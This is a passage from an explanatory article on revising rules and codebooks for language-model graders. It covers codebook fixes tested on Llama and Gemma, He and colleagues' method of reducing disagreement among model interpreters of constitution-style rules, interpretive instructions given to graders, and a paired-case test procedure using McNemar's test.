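Llama used the summit codebook's "descriptive" category too often. Of the 70 statements it labeled descriptive in the development sample, 29 belonged in other categories. Tai and Li traced this to a contradiction between one clause, which treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, and other guidance, which allowed statements about the future to count as claiming or sharing credit.

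Adding two sentences to the rule resolved the problem. A "must" or "should" statement now counts as descriptive "only when it credits no specific actor". One that credits the speaker's own government counts as claiming credit, and one that credits the EU or its partners counts as sharing credit.

The problem may have gone unnoticed because the original coders didn't rely on the text alone. Tai and Li cite earlier work in which coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language-model grader, like the second group, has only the written text to work from.

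On the held-out sample, the F1 score for sharing credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and the average over the four categories rose from 0.651 to 0.679. The score for descriptive statements fell from 0.623 to 0.605 because Llama recognized 59% of them, down from 67%.

The loss on descriptive statements matters more in the full collection, where they make up 60.5% of the statements, than in the held-out sample, where they are 100 of 321. Accuracy on the full collection is the average of the categories' recall, weighted by each category's share. Losing 8 points on 60.5% of the statements lowers accuracy by about 4.8 points. The other categories gained at most 11 points each on the remaining 39.5%, which raises accuracy by no more than 4.3 points. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the revision would slightly lower accuracy on the full collection, although it raised the average score on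 the balanced sample.

A team that tests a behavior rule on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden answers has to make the same correction before estimating how many errors the new wording will cause in practice.

### Which revisions worked for a second model

Tai and Li repeated the tests with Gemma 4 31B, using the same documents, prompts and codebook versions. On the Pakistan codebook, both models did worst on "Other", often failing on the same documents. Llama had labeled 15 of the 50 "Other" documents in the development sample as assassinations. Gemma made the same error on nine, all among Llama's 15. Errors that two models share are more likely to come from the text or the labels than from either model.

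The revisions written for Llama also helped Gemma, whose held-out score rose by 0.052 for "Other" and 0.080 for riots. Nearly all of Gemma's gain for "Other" came from the first revision. The change to "Assassination", which had helped Llama, added almost nothing to that gain.

The summit revision did not carry over to the held-out data, where Gemma's average score went from 0.658 to 0.654. Gemma mainly had trouble with statements that credit both the speaker's government and the EU, which it tended to label as claiming credit. Tai and Li therefore wrote another clause saying that such joint credit is shared credit, and tested it on both models.

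| Model | Sample | Average F1 before the clause | Average F1 after the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Development | 0.717 | 0.687 |
| Gemma | Held-out | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| Llama | Development | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| Llama | Held-out | 0.679 | 0.644 |

On the held-out sample, the clause helped Gemma slightly and made Llama worse, because Llama applied it too broadly. On the development sample, the clause had made Gemma worse and helped Llama. A team that relied on the development sample would have rejected the clause for Gemma and adopted it for Llama, and the held-out results suggest that both decisions would have been mistakes. Only Llama's held-out decline has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The other three changes could be noise, which is also a reason not to act on them.

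Tai and Li suggest an explanation for the difference between the codebooks. The conditions for "Other" were clearly inadequate, and both models had trouble with them. The summit codebook never defined what counts as claiming credit, so each model applied its own definition. A clause that corrects one model's errors can then cause errors in a model that applied a different definition.

### Revising rules to reduce disagreement

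The audit needs reference labels, which behavior rules often lack. He and colleagues avoided this requirement by measuring how much interpreters disagree about a rule. For a scenario s and a set of rules C, the disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

D(s, C) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. With 12 interpreters and a yes-or-no verdict, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. The goal is to find the rules C that minimize:

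max over s of D(s, C) + λ × Ω(C)

The first term is the disagreement on the most disputed scenario. Ω penalizes undesirable revisions, such as those that differ greatly from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

This objective suits exceptions, because a rule can be clear in nearly every case while its readers still disagree where the exception applies. In practice, He and colleagues collected scenarios with a disagreement of at least 0.9 and tried to reduce the average over a small set of them, rather than searching for the single worst scenario. That average can fall while readers remain evenly split on one rare kind of case.

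The panel of interpreters was one model, Qwen2.5-32B, given 12 different instructions for reading each rule, adapted from the principles judges use to interpret statutes. For example, it was told to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, to serve the rule's purpose, or to treat any list as complete. A smaller model wrote the revisions. Its training reward gave 80% of the weight to agreement among the interpreters and 20% to similarity with the original text.

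He et al. started from 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and revised the five that caused the most disagreement. They then tested the revisions on 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, none of which they had used to write the revisions. Seven people also judged whether each revision kept the original meaning. In the last column, 1 means all seven thought the revision mostly kept the meaning, and −1 means all seven thought it didn't.

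| The response must originally... | The response must now... | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
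| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A strict reader could fail a pancake recipe under the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but the recipe clearly passes the new rule because it doesn't promote torture. Few everyday conversations mention torture, so much of the new agreement probably comes from irrelevant answers like this. One drawback is that a neutral description of slavery arguably breaks the original rule but not the new one. These revisions also don't support the idea that positive wording is always clearer.

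Some revisions failed the check for meaning. A different method, in which a model simply proposed new wordings round after round, turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for at least one "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". A grader can easily check whether an answer contains a rhyme, but the rule no longer concerns long-term risk. The seven people scored this revision −0.86. A person has to review these revisions, as with RuleForge's redrafts.

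### How agreement can rise while verdicts get worse

Suppose 12 interpreters grade an answer that repeats the printed dose to an adult. Under the old wording, eight permit it and four report a violation, so the disagreement is 0.92. After a revision, all 12 report a violation. Disagreement falls to 0, but missed exceptions rise from four to 12.

He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a revision matches what the rule's author intended. The risk is larger because all 12 interpreters are the same model and may share a blind spot. The disagreement scores also don't show which verdict the interpreters agreed on. In the last two rows of the table, for example, the interpreters became almost unanimous, but they could now be either passing or failing a pancake recipe that has no bearing on the future of humanity.

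Disagreement still helps the team find cases that need a decision. A person can settle them, and the team can then use them as labeled tests.

### Telling the grader how to interpret a rule

He and colleagues also tried leaving the rules unchanged and telling the graders how to read them. This time the panel was five different open models, and each received the same instruction. The researchers again chose the five rules with the most disagreement, which were different from those in the revision experiment.

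| The response must... | Disagreement with no instruction | Lowest disagreement | Instruction that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat lists as complete |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word a meaning |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat lists as complete |
| minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the rule's purpose, or make its parts compatible |
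| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make the rule's parts compatible |

No instruction was best for every rule. Telling the models to leave uncovered situations outside the rule reduced disagreement about caution from 0.56 to 0.45, but disagreement about human control rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Because the table shows the best of 12 instructions for each rule, a team choosing one in advance would probably do less well.

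The instruction most relevant to exceptions is that a specific provision prevails over a general one. It reduced disagreement on all five rules, by 0.08 on average, although none of them contains an exception. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the models a shared instruction, whatever its content.

The drops in disagreement here aren't comparable with those in the revision experiment, which look larger, because the rules and the panels were different. Five separate models can disagree for more reasons than one model reading a rule in 12 ways.

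When a rule has an exception, revising the text has a practical advantage over instructing the grader how to read it. "Read the rule narrowly" could mean reading the prohibition narrowly, which permits more, or reading the exception narrowly, which permits less. The instruction also affects every rule in the prompt, so it can cause errors elsewhere, much as the enhanced prompt for the spacecraft statute replaced one kind of error with another. An instruction is more useful when the team can't change the text, for example because the rule comes from a regulator.

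### A test that a drafter can run

A drafter can combine these methods to measure exception errors directly, using pairs of cases that differ only in whether the exception applies. In one pair, the assistant repeats the printed dose for an adult in the first case and for an eight-year-old in the second, with the rest of the text unchanged. In another pair, the assistant repeats an adult's dose exactly in both cases, but in the second it also suggests doubling it. The correct verdicts within a pair are opposites, so a wording that only makes the grader more lenient will fix the verdict on one case and make the other wrong.

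The procedure is as follows:

1. Have two people label the cases without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle or remove any case on which they disagree.
2. Set aside most of the pairs as held-out cases, keeping both members of a pair together. Use only the remaining pairs to write the new wording.
3. Grade the held-out cases with both wordings, on the same model and with the same settings, at about the same time. If verdicts vary between runs, grade each case several times and use the majority verdict.
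4. For each kind of error, count how many the new wording fixes and how many it adds.

If the team edits the wording again after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out cases.

Tai and Li offer a rough guide to how many cases a test needs. If a revision fixes errors without adding any, about eight fixes are enough to detect an improvement at conventional statistical thresholds. If the grader errs in a share p of the relevant cases and the revision fixes all of those errors, the test needs about 8/p cases. If the grader misses 10% of exceptions, for example, the test needs at least 80 cases where the exception applies. It needs more if the revision also adds errors.

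Suppose a team tests a new wording on 100 pairs, or 200 cases. It fixes 24 errors and adds 10. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of verdicts on the same cases, uses only the cases where one wording was right and the other wrong:

(24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 196 / 34 = 5.76

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the new wording seems better overall. The result looks different when the team counts the two kinds of error separately.

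| Error | Fixed | Added | Net change | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | 20 | 1 | −19 | 17.19 |
| Wrongly granted exceptions | 4 | 9 | +5 | 1.92 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | −14 | 5.76 |

The new wording greatly reduces missed exceptions, but wrongly granted exceptions have risen by five. That rise isn't statistically significant, but it could still be a real problem, because 13 changed verdicts are too few to rule one out. If the same pattern continued, the team would need about twice as many cases where the exception doesn't apply for the rise to be significant at the 5% level, and about four times as many for an 80% chance of detecting it.

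The separate rows are also statistically sounder than the total. McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent, but the total includes both members of each pair, which share most of their text. Each of the first two rows includes only one member of each pair.

Whether the team should adopt the new wording depends on the mix of answers it will grade. The wording removes 19 errors per 100 permitted label answers and adds 5 per 100 violations, so it causes more errors than it prevents if violations outnumber permitted label answers by more than 3.8 to 1. Even below that ratio, a team that filters training data may reject it, since wrongly granted exceptions do more damage there. The team should set the largest acceptable rise in each kind of error before running the test, so that a lower error total doesn't influence the decision.

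Once a wording passes, the team should test it the same way on any other model that will serve as a grader, because a clause that improves one model's grading can worsen another's. The team should also keep the old wording and retest both versions whenever the provider updates the model, to see whether the revision still helps.
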